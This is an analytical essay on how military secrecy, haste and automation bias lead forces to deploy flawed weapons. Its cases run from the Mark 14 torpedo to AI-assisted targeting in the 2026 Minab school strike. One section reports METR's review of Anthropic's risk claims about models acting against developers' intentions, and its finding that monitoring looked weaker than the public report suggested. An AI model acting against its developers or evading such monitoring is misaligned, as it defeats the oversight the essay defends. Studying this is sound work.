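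Her argument applies only partly to military AI. Cryptographers have long designed codes to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key, and if a key leaks, the users can choose another. A recognition model has no key to change. Its weaknesses lie in millions of learned numbers, and engineers have to retrain the model to remove those weaknesses. Open scrutiny would help the navy find the model's flaws sooner, but the flaws might become public faster than the engineers could repair them.

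An AI model can try thousands of routes into a simulated network overnight, but an enemy without the boat's software has to test his ideas at sea. If attacks transfer between similar models, though, he can train his own recogniser on pictures of trawlers and speedboats, search it for weaknesses, and try the most promising attacks on the real boat. This is easier if the navy builds its software from commercial parts. Similarity between models therefore makes a weakness both more harmful to disclose and harder to keep secret.

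### How a force misleads itself

The officer who sent the patrol boat out among the trawlers at sunrise had read its average error rate but nothing about glare. Green and Long describe American planners in a similar position. The Department of Defense restricts access to its most sensitive projects through "special access programs". Even in classified war games, many players are not on the access lists, so they have to take it on trust that a secret weapon exists and will work. One wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Some officials can see every programme in the department but are not allowed to see those of the intelligence agencies, and the few people who know about both are usually too senior and busy to think through how the weapons fit together. Green and Long worry mainly that planners will make poor use of hidden strengths, but planners who know only that a weapon works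 also don't know the conditions in which it fails.

Secrecy also prevents practice. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's 2019 article, objects that a weapon kept completely hidden is likely to underperform because its users never train with it in realistic conditions. A crew that has practised with the patrol boat at every hour of the day will discover the glare. If the navy keeps the boat in a shed to hide it from satellites, the crew may not discover the glare until it patrols at dawn during a war.

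Bad news can also disappear as reports move up through an organisation. If four people in a row each pass on 70% of the serious findings, only 24% reach the top. A test engineer might write that the software misread one vessel in 20 in low sun. Her manager, defending next year's budget, writes that performance varies with the light. The programme office then tells the admiral that the boat met its overall target, which is true. This happens in open organisations too, but secrecy makes it harder to correct, because the admiral cannot ask an outside expert and a manager who leaves out an awkward result can say that it belonged in a restricted compartment.

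Some flaws never get into a report because nobody inside the programme looks for them. People had used the Go program KataGo for years before researchers trained an attacker that exposed its blind spot. A classified programme can employ its own attackers, but it has to choose them from the smaller pool of people with clearances, who may share the designers' assumptions. It also cannot invite the thousands of outsiders who probe popular software out of curiosity or for a reward.

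Services and allies that keep their incident records separate can each miss a pattern that they would see together. Suppose ten navies operate the same boat, and it has a fault that appears once in every 1,000 encounters in fog. If each navy logs 300 such encounters, its chance of seeing the fault even once is 26%. If they pool all 3,000 encounters in one database, the chance that the group sees it is 95%. A navy that sees the fault once may dismiss it as a fluke, whereas three matching reports from three navies would be hard to ignore. But a shared database is an attractive target for spies, and each ally has to trust the security of the other nine.

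Rivals can also mislead each other by displaying their successes and hiding their failures. Each then compares its own full record with only the other's successes. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and guns visibly on deck, while better American ships looked unimpressive because they kept theirs inside the hull. Luttwak wrote that advanced weapons are "black boxes" in peacetime, and even specialists misjudge them. This is more true of software, because observers have nothing to look at. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* adds that a state may reveal a secret weapon in a crisis to compensate for weakness on the battlefield, so an impressive demonstration can be a sign of weakness elsewhere.

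An exaggerated reputation can protect the patrol boat, since a neighbouring country that overrates it may decide not to challenge it. But that country may also rush its own boat into service to catch up, with fewer trials and more undiscovered flaws. If the navy then overrates the neighbour's boat, the navy will rush too.

### What silence tells a commander

A simple calculation shows how much damage withheld findings can do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new system has a serious flaw. If it does, tests catch the flaw 80% of the time, and a finding reaches the commander with probability r. Tests never report a flaw that isn't there. The commander hears nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is flawed anyway is

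> 0.4(1 − 0.8r) / [0.4(1 − 0.8r) + 0.6]

It is easier to follow with 100 such systems, of which 40 have a serious flaw.

| Out of 100 systems | Every finding reaches her (r = 1) | One finding in four reaches her (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and she hears of it | 32 | 8 |
| Flawed, but someone withholds the finding | 0 | 24 |
| Flawed, but the tests miss it | 8 | 8 |
| Sound | 60 | 60 |
| Systems she hears nothing bad about | 68 | 92 |
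| Share of those that are flawed | 12% | 35% |

If every finding is reported, hearing of no flaw lowers the chance that one exists from 40% to 12%. If three in four findings go unreported, it lowers the chance only to 35%. In that case, a commander who thinks she hears every finding will put the chance at 12% when it is 35%, while one who knows she hears only a quarter of them will correctly put it at 35%. Both commanders lack the same reports, but only the first is overconfident, because she misjudges r, the share of findings that are reported.

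Withholding findings harms the navy even when the commander knows about it. Suppose a sound system in service gains the navy 1 point, a flawed one loses it 3, and a system left in harbour counts as 0. She should then field a system only if the chance of a flaw is below 25%. If every finding reaches her, she fields the 68 systems with no bad reports, and the navy gains 60 − (8 × 3) = 36 points. If only one finding in four reaches her, 92 systems have no bad reports, and 32 of those are flawed. If she knows how many findings are missing, she fields none and the navy gains nothing. If she believes she has them all, she fields all 92, and the navy's score is 60 − (32 × 3) = −36. Withholding the findings therefore leaves the navy 36 points worse off, and a further 36 if she doesn't know they were withheld.

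A commander who knew that r was low would have better options than leaving all the boats in harbour. She could run her own trials, restrict the boats to conditions she had seen them handle, or ask for access to the compartment. She would do none of these if she assumed that the boats had no weaknesses because none had been reported to her.

The formula depends only on the product of r and the tests' success rate. Tests that catch one flaw in five, with every finding reported, leave the same 35% as tests that catch four in five with three-quarters of the findings withheld. A commander can therefore be just as overconfident when her organisation hides nothing from her, if its testers are weak and she thinks they are good. Tougher testers would help her much more than greater openness inside the navy would.

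The calculation also assumes that every flaw is equally likely to reach her. In a system that grades secrets by the harm their release could do, the flaws an enemy could exploit most easily are shared with the fewest people. If r is 0.1 for those flaws, hearing of none lowers the chance that one exists from 40% to only 38%.

She cannot learn r from the silence. An auditor with access to every compartment could estimate r from past programmes by counting the serious findings and checking how many had reached the commanders at the time. The navy could tell its officers the result without describing any flaw. An enemy who saw a figure of 25% would learn that the boats had undisclosed weaknesses, but not where to look for them.

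### Perceived and actual effectiveness

The gap between 12% and 35% is an example of a more general problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) distinguishes how well a military technology works from how well people think it works. He was responsible for emerging capabilities at the Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024, and he expects many uses of AI to pass through three periods. In the early "automation bias" period, people overrate the technology and stop looking for its mistakes. In the "trust gap" period that follows, the technology has improved but people underrate it, often because of early accidents. In the "calibrated" period, people have enough experience to judge the technology roughly correctly.

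The commander who believes the figure is 12% when it is 35% has an automation-bias problem. She might also make the reverse mistake after a bad accident, by assuming that people are still hiding three findings in four when they have begun to report them all. She would then leave 68 systems in harbour and give up the gain of 36. Horowitz's historical example of a trust gap is the Union army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones already available.

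Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are so enthusiastic about an algorithm that they field it before researchers have dealt with its safety and reliability problems. Secrecy about flaws can prolong that enthusiasm, and so can a policy that puts speed first, like the Pentagon's January strategy.

Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt that any of this is inevitable. Militaries want their systems to work, so they test them strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has been a key obstacle to its adoption in the US armed forces. But the manager who edits the test report and the security officer who limits its circulation may have stronger motives than the navy's interest in a working boat. Each can do the job well and still leave the planning officer with the wrong number.

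Horowitz's main subject is nuclear forces, and he offers the three periods as a conceptual model because there is little evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in those forces. He recommends training and education so that users understand what algorithms can and cannot do. In earlier research, he and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it. General training would teach the planning officer that recognition software can fail in unfamiliar light, and she might then ask about dawn. But she would learn that this boat fails when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon only if someone let her see the report.

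Telling the operator about the glare might not be enough either. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An operator who has read about the glare may still trust the box on her screen at sunrise. She needs practice in overruling the system, and the navy cannot run that exercise while hiding the glare problem from her.

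## What does the record of fielded weapons show?

American submarine crews went to war in December 1941 with much the same handicap as that operator. They had never practised with the most important part of their torpedoes because the navy had kept it secret from them. This is probably the clearest case of secrecy misleading a force, but even here secrecy explains only some of what went wrong.

When a secret weapon fails, an investigator must show three things to blame secrecy for an overconfident deployment. First, someone in the force knew about the weakness or could have found it with ordinary effort. Second, secrecy, rather than a small budget or stubborn officials, kept that knowledge from the people who decided how to use the weapon. Third, those people were willing to act on it. Few known cases meet all three conditions.

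### A torpedo too secret to fire

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's standard submarine torpedo at the start of the Second World War. Most torpedoes of the time exploded when they struck a ship's side. The Mark 14 carried a new device, the Mark 6 exploder, which could also sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the torpedo beneath the keel, where the blast can break a ship in two. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance had developed the exploder in secret. According to Clay Blair's history *Silent Victory* (1975), the bureau wrote a manual for it and then locked the manual in a safe instead of printing it.

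The bureau knew little more than the crews did. It had tested the magnetic device with live torpedoes against a real ship only once, in 1926, when it fired two at an old submarine. The first failed to explode and the second sank the target. One success in two attempts is consistent with any true success rate from about 1% to 99%. Torpedoes cost around $10,000 each, and during the Depression the navy was reluctant to destroy them in tests. When the head of the navy offered the bureau an old destroyer as another target, he forbade live warheads and wanted the bureau to pay for raising the ship if a torpedo hit it by mistake.

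The torpedo turned out to have three serious faults. It ran too deep, the magnetic device often fired early or not at all, and the contact pin tended to jam when the torpedo struck squarely. Each fault made the others harder to recognise. In the first weeks of the war one submarine, the *Sargo*, fired 13 torpedoes without sinking anything, and the bureau blamed the crews' aim.

Officers in the Pacific eventually did the testing themselves. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia and measured the depth of the holes. The torpedoes were running about 11 feet deeper than their settings, which the bureau conceded that August. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic device in June 1943. A month later the *Tinosa* fired nine torpedoes from an ideal position at a whaling factory ship it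 had already stopped, and all nine were duds. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped dummy warheads from a crane until they found the jammed pin, which they fixed nearly two years into the war.

Secrecy clearly did harm with the magnetic device, because crews could not train with it and engineers outside the bureau could not question it. But secrecy did not hide the depth fault, which anyone with a net could have found in peacetime. The contact mechanism had worked in slower torpedoes, and nobody had checked it properly at the Mark 14's speed. Even with the magnetic device, the bureau was not hiding bad results, because it had hardly any results at all. Secrecy prolonged one of the three faults, and thrift and pride account for most of the rest. The secret may not have been worth much either, since Britain and Germany had already fielded magnetic exploders and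 had trouble with them.

The history of the same submarines also offers an argument for secrecy. In June 1943 Congressman Andrew May told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode at too shallow a depth. Lockwood later estimated that the remark led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. Nobody has shown that the Japanese changed their settings because of it, so the figure is an angry commander's guess. But keeping this secret had not harmed the Americans, because the crews who depended on it knew how deep they could dive.

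### Test results that officials did not believe

GAO's 2018 study *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reviewed cybersecurity tests that the Department of Defense had run between 2012 and 2017. In nearly all the major weapons that had reached operational testing, the testers found vulnerabilities that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job.

The teams mostly used simple tools. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made users' screens display an instruction to insert two quarters to continue. One system's intrusion alarm worked correctly, but the users ignored it because it was always red.

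Weapons programme officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities that an earlier assessment had found. The criticism that the tests were unrealistic is sometimes fair, because testers may start with access that an enemy would first have to gain. But a test team has only days or weeks, while a hostile state can take as long as it likes, so the tests probably also missed many vulnerabilities.

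Classification did some harm by restricting who could learn about vulnerabilities. Officials told GAO that if an enemy attacked a weapon's software, the intelligence agencies might be unable to give the details to the weapon's programme office. A flaw discovered by one programme could therefore survive in another that used similar parts. GAO's public report doesn't name the weapons, so a ship's captain who read about the password guessed in nine seconds could not tell from the report whether it protected a system on her ship.

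Secrecy does not explain the disbelief, however, because the officials who called the results unrealistic had access to them. In terms of the earlier calculation about the commander and her 100 systems, the findings reached the right person, who discounted them. A reform that only improved the flow of reports would not have changed this.

### A fault that exercises had already shown

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles, and it can do so largely automatically. In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A third battery locked its radar on an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy system and fired a missile at it, injuring no one.

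In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the department, published an unclassified summary of its investigation. It judged that Patriot had done well at its main task and probably destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But it found that the electronic signal aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly had worked very poorly, and that the batteries received too little information from other radars. In Iraq the crews faced nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by their own side, but Patriot had been designed for heavy missile attacks. Its operating rules were therefore largely automatic, and crews learned to trust the software.

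The armed forces already knew about the identification problem. Exercises had exposed it many times, and the board wrote that it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. There is no sign that a security rule kept the problem from commanders. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, put much of the blame on crews' uncritical trust in the machine and on training that drilled them in procedures without teaching them when to doubt the machine.

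Better testing could not have removed all of the risk. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. If there were one million, the three incidents give an error rate of three in a million. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed a million encounters without a failure to show beforehand that the rate was lower than that. But it took no such testing to see that a system designed for heavy missile attacks was about to operate among large numbers of friendly aircraft.

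The board kept its full report classified, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how thoroughly the Army has dealt with the problem since. The report was classified after the deaths, so its secrecy did not contribute to them.

### Does publicity stop a bad weapon?

If hidden flaws lead to overconfident deployment, publishing them should prevent it. Two American programmes with well-publicised flaws ended in opposite ways.

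The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect the Army's armoured columns. The watchdog group POGO, in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, lists it among the embarrassments that led Congress to create an independent office for operational testing in 1983. In the most famous press story about the gun, it swung round during a demonstration and pointed at the stand where the visiting officers were sitting. After realistic trials in 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme, on which the government had spent about $1.8 billion. He said the gun did not improve enough on existing weapons to justify the cost.

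Publicity may have helped, but Weinberger would have received the test results without it. Soviet helicopters were also acquiring missiles that could hit a tank from beyond the gun's range. To keep the gun, the Army had to justify it despite poor results, constant ridicule and the fact that it could no longer perform its mission.

The F-35 fighter programme continued despite years of bad reviews from the same testing office. In its January 2020 report, the office counted 873 unresolved deficiencies, 13 of them in the most serious category. The Marine Corps had declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015, and the department approved full-rate production in March 2024, after the manufacturer had delivered roughly a thousand aircraft. As POGO explains, a defence secretary may go ahead with full production even when the testers report serious deficiencies, and Congress may pay for it.

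The F-35's buyers knew about its faults. They decided that an imperfect aircraft was better than the alternatives, and many of the 873 items were minor. The programme also had suppliers in most American states and foreign customers waiting to buy the aircraft, and the services were counting on it to replace several ageing types. The Sergeant York had far less support. Two programmes cannot show how often publicity changes a decision, but they do show that publicity is not enough without somebody who has the power and the wish to act on it.

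The public learned of the Navy's 2025 tests of uncrewed boats only through leaks. In August, Reuters reported that a boat had stalled during a trial off California. While officials tried to fix its software, a second boat ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another uncrewed boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, whose captain had to be rescued. The Wall Street Journal later described an exercise in May in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril software stopped responding and crews had to tow them in.

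According to the Journal, sailors had warned in a written report of a risk to life, so problems were being reported inside the Navy even though the Navy was not telling the public. After the collision, the department's innovation unit paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Anduril said that failures of this kind are a normal part of development, which is fair, since the purpose of a trial is to let boats fail outside combat. Nothing reported so far shows that secrecy led the Navy to deploy these boats too early. It is also unclear from the leaks whether the Navy's next order took account of the results.

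### Players who had read the warning

The officials in the cybersecurity study discounted bad news about their own weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer saw people do something similar with a weapon aimed at an enemy. Their study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) used a wargame in which 580 players, working in groups, acted as the leaders of an invented nuclear-armed state in a crisis. Some groups received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command systems, some learned that their own nuclear command systems had a cyber vulnerability, and others faced both conditions or neither.

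The groups that had the cyber weapon tended to place too much confidence in it and attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than the one many strategists had expected, which was that a government that thinks an enemy can disable its nuclear forces might fire them while it still can. The groups that learned of their own vulnerability did not rush to use nuclear weapons first.

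Schneider recalls in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that the materials given to these players described the extent and duration of the weapon's effects as unclear. Facing a crisis with no good way out, the players wishfully disregarded this uncertainty. Those with little knowledge of nuclear strategy were the most inclined to do so.

The experiment was a game, with no real casualties and no real cabinet making the decisions. It also varied only whether a group had the weapon, not how frankly the briefing described it, so it cannot show how much worse the players would have done without the warning. Still, it is evidence against the idea that one honest sentence in a briefing is enough to prevent overconfidence.

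Groups that knew about the flaw in their own command systems were also more inclined to give subordinates advance authority to launch, or to automate part of the decision. Either measure would keep the forces usable if communications failed, but would also make an accidental launch more likely. A force that learns about a weakness may therefore respond in a way that creates a greater danger.

### The school at Minab

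The 2026 Iran war is the largest test so far of AI-assisted targeting, and the evidence about its worst known failure is still mostly secret. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the pace at roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the first day, 28 February, missiles struck the primary school in Minab, which stood within the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

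The US government has officially established very little in public. Military investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were probably responsible, according to the Reuters report in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). According to Airwars, the United States had not admitted harming civilians as of June and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Around the same time, President Trump told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the missiles were American.

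A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school and that the attack was a war crime. According to the mission, US forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, did not verify it sufficiently and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for such inquiries and is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

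Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) cites one who said that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier. The discovery did not spread far enough between staffs and agencies to reach the people who prepared the targets. A source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* said that a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

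In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. According to Erfan's (2026) newsletter summary of it, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the analyst had recorded the finding in 2019 in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. A satellite image from the year before already showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. The newsletter's headline overstates what is known, because the Pentagon has published no finding that blames anyone or anything.

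The reports about Maven's role rest on the same investigation. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended it as a target, and some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

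The UN mission describes unverified information about a person, while Bloomberg's sources describe an old label on a building. Both accounts could be true, but the two mistakes need different remedies, because a better database would correct the label but wouldn't help with a bad tip.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack essay and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was getting too much of the blame. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. But Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and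 prioritise targets. Without the logs, outsiders can't establish what Claude was used for or whether it contributed to this strike.

Nobody has reported that software ordered the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his assessment, not a finding. The public does not know who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen or how long they looked at it.

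The answers are presumably in the military's investigation. Service members gave interviews for an inquiry that began in March, and CNN found that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The elections were held on 3 November, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reviewed the campaign.

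A report on how American forces choose targets contains secrets, but the Defense Department can admit a mistake without publishing its methods. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

No published account says that a classification rule stopped the analyst's note from being passed on, so the lost note does not prove what secrecy does, even though it resembles the glare report in its compartment. Two unconnected databases would have had the same result even if their contents had been public. Some of the other reported weaknesses were widely known inside the Pentagon. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list of protected sites was out of date.

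### An AI company's redactions

Comparisons of how the same reviewers judge a system's safety with and without the withheld evidence are rare, but a review from outside the armed forces comes close. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models carried a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

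METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

A company is an imperfect comparison for a navy. Anthropic let the reviewers see the material and publish their disagreement, which a defence ministry would seldom do with a weapon's test file. It may have made its cuts for commercial as well as security reasons, and it faced no imminent attack. More importantly, only outside readers were at risk of being misled, because Anthropic's own staff had the examples. The review therefore shows that selective publication can make a system look better than it is, but not that secrecy deceived the people in charge of it.

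### Secrecy and its rivals

The cases support several explanations of overconfident deployment, and secrecy alone is seldom the best one. The ratings here are judgements about the public evidence.

| Case | Secrecy | Haste | Too little testing | Overtrust in automation | Known problem left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo | Strong for one fault of three | Weak | Strong | Does not apply | Strong once crews complained |
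| Patriot, 2003 | None found | Some | Weak, as exercises had shown the fault | Strong | Strong |
| Weapon cybersecurity, 2012–17 | Some, by blocking shared lessons | Unclear | Some | Does not apply | Strong |
| Uncrewed boats, 2025 | None shown | Plausible | Weak, as trials exposed the faults | None shown | Unclear |
| Minab, 2026 | Possible | Reported | Unclear | Reported | Reported |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that somebody in the force repeatedly knew about the problem, often through official channels, and the organisation carried on. This weakens the case for secrecy as the main cause, because disclosure does little good when the people responsible already have the information.

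The evidence that haste played a part in the Iran war is strong but circumstantial. The Pentagon's January strategy created a board that could waive testing rules not required by law, and it told the department to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody can map how a new model fails in that time. They expect the policy to backfire because troops stop using tools they have learned to distrust. The department then missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. In the Minab case, according to Erfan, staff were finishing target lists in minutes instead of hours, while cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

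People under pressure can make this kind of mistake without any AI. O'Connor recalls the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed crew members. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the same errors faster. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody will check the results afterwards.

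Automation bias is best documented in the Patriot shootings, where investigators could study the crews and their training. The evidence for it at Minab comes from anonymous accounts. The worry is still widespread. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

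These explanations are hard to separate because their effects multiply. Suppose a warning about a bad target reaches the planners 90% of the time, and a reviewer with enough time catches 80% of the bad targets that arrive without one. Then 2% of bad targets get through. If secrecy cuts the warnings to 50%, then 10% get through. If haste alone cuts the reviewer's catch rate to 20%, then 8% get through. If both happen, 40% get through. Secrecy alone adds 8 percentage points and haste alone adds 6, but together they add 38. There is no correct way to divide the other 24 points between them, so there may be no answer when an inquiry asks which one caused a particular strike.

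Secrecy about a weakness is therefore most dangerous when a force is in a hurry. A navy with months to spare has time for a suspicious crew to rediscover the glare problem, but one that has ordered its planners to approve a thousand targets in a day depends heavily on the warnings it already has.

All these cases come from a biased sample, because historians and journalists learn about secret weaknesses mainly when something goes wrong. If a navy hid a flaw from its enemy, told its own crews and repaired the software within six months, there would be no scandal or inquiry, and probably no public record. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often secrecy works, but better evidence of how it fails. The failures usually involved a skipped test, a rushed decision or an official who did not want to hear about the problem.

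## What must a military disclose to its own overseers and public?

In most of these failures, somebody in the force already knew about the problem. Disclosure laws are meant to get the finding to someone outside the programme, such as an independent tester, an auditor or a committee of legislators. These people can hold security clearances, so the navy could in principle tell them everything about the patrol boat's glare problem without telling the enemy. In the United States, what they learn in practice depends on how the navy buys the boat, how secret the boat is and whether they have time to read the file.

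### The independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a series of weapons had failed when soldiers used them. The president appoints the director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent. Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the director independent of the officials who buy weapons and lets the director send observers to any operational test and see any department record the job requires. The director's annual report is due by 31 January and goes to the defence secretary and Congress at the same time, so the secretary has little chance to soften it first. The report must also assess any waivers of testing requirements.

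Other rules keep manufacturers from evaluating their own systems. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a guide to the same body of law, explains that contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests. Tests that use only computer models do not count as operational tests. If a weapon performs badly, the office reports it and recommends repairs. The office can refuse to approve a test plan, but it cannot stop a weapon, as the F-35 showed.

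The latest results are in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). The office judged the combat effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, a result this bad or worse would occur about one year in five even if the true rate were still 53%. More worryingly, 10 of the year's 28 evaluations lacked the data for a full assessment.

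### What the public may read

If the director sends Congress a restricted report, the law requires a second version that anyone may read. This applies to classified reports and to "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but may still be kept from the public. Congress added the second category in December 2022, after a dispute over the report issued that January. The office had produced a restricted edition for the first time, and Breaking Defense found that the public edition lacked performance data on more than 20 programmes. POGO obtained and published the restricted edition, which, according to Inside Defense, showed that the F-35 fleet was available only 61% of the time on average, below the Pentagon's own goal. Breaking Defense reported that the office went back to a single edition a year later.

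That figure would help an enemy planner estimate how many jets can fly on a given day, but a legislator who is about to pay for more of them needs it too. Because it is an average, like the patrol boat's one error in 400, the enemy cannot learn from it how to ground the jets that still fly.

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* This is the aggregation problem described earlier, and AI makes it worse because a model can read 25 volumes in minutes.

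But removing the links was a poor remedy. POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the department's website on 17 August, and it published links to them. Foreign intelligence services had presumably saved copies years ago, so the change mainly affected ordinary readers. POGO also thinks the removal breaks the law on unrestricted versions and another requiring the department to post its reports to Congress on a public website. The department has a better argument for restricting future reports, because no rival has copied them yet, but an official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether it plans to restrict them.

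Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in a letter that public reports help ensure that "critical deficiencies are fixed" (quoted in Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The histories of the Sergeant York and the F-35 give that claim mixed support. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the need to hide the results proves the weapons are "garbage". This doesn't follow, because a military would also want to hide the flaws of a good weapon.

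### Fewer people to look for flaws

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and eliminate every function that was redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) reports that the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, and later recovered to 45. It also reports that the naval warfare team, which would oversee a boat like ours, went from 15 posts to six, then back up to eight.

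The office's list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 to 173 in one year. Part of this drop was harmless, because some programmes had finished testing and the services had cancelled or merged others. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about two to nearly four, though this is a rough measure because the posts include administrative staff and leave out military staff. The officials who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made it harder to work on classified programmes.

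These officials warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times (2026) points out that GAO found a risk but did not confirm that any fielded weapon had such a flaw. The officials also had an interest in arguing for a larger office, although few people are better placed to judge. An undocumented flaw is harder to deal with than a classified one, because a legislator with a clearance can demand a secret report only if someone has written it.

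New military AI could easily reach troops without the office's scrutiny if the services buy it through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active programmes on this track. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them, but its formal mandate does not mention the fast track. Staff told GAO that the services might use this track to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

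Hegseth's memo cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. He expected to save $300 million a year. In a November speech he said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He has a point, because troops can die waiting for a weapon as well as from using a bad one. But the department can only judge this trade-off if somebody measures how well the new weapons work. Responsible Statecraft notes that independent assessments have found that the office's tests do not cause undue delay or expense.

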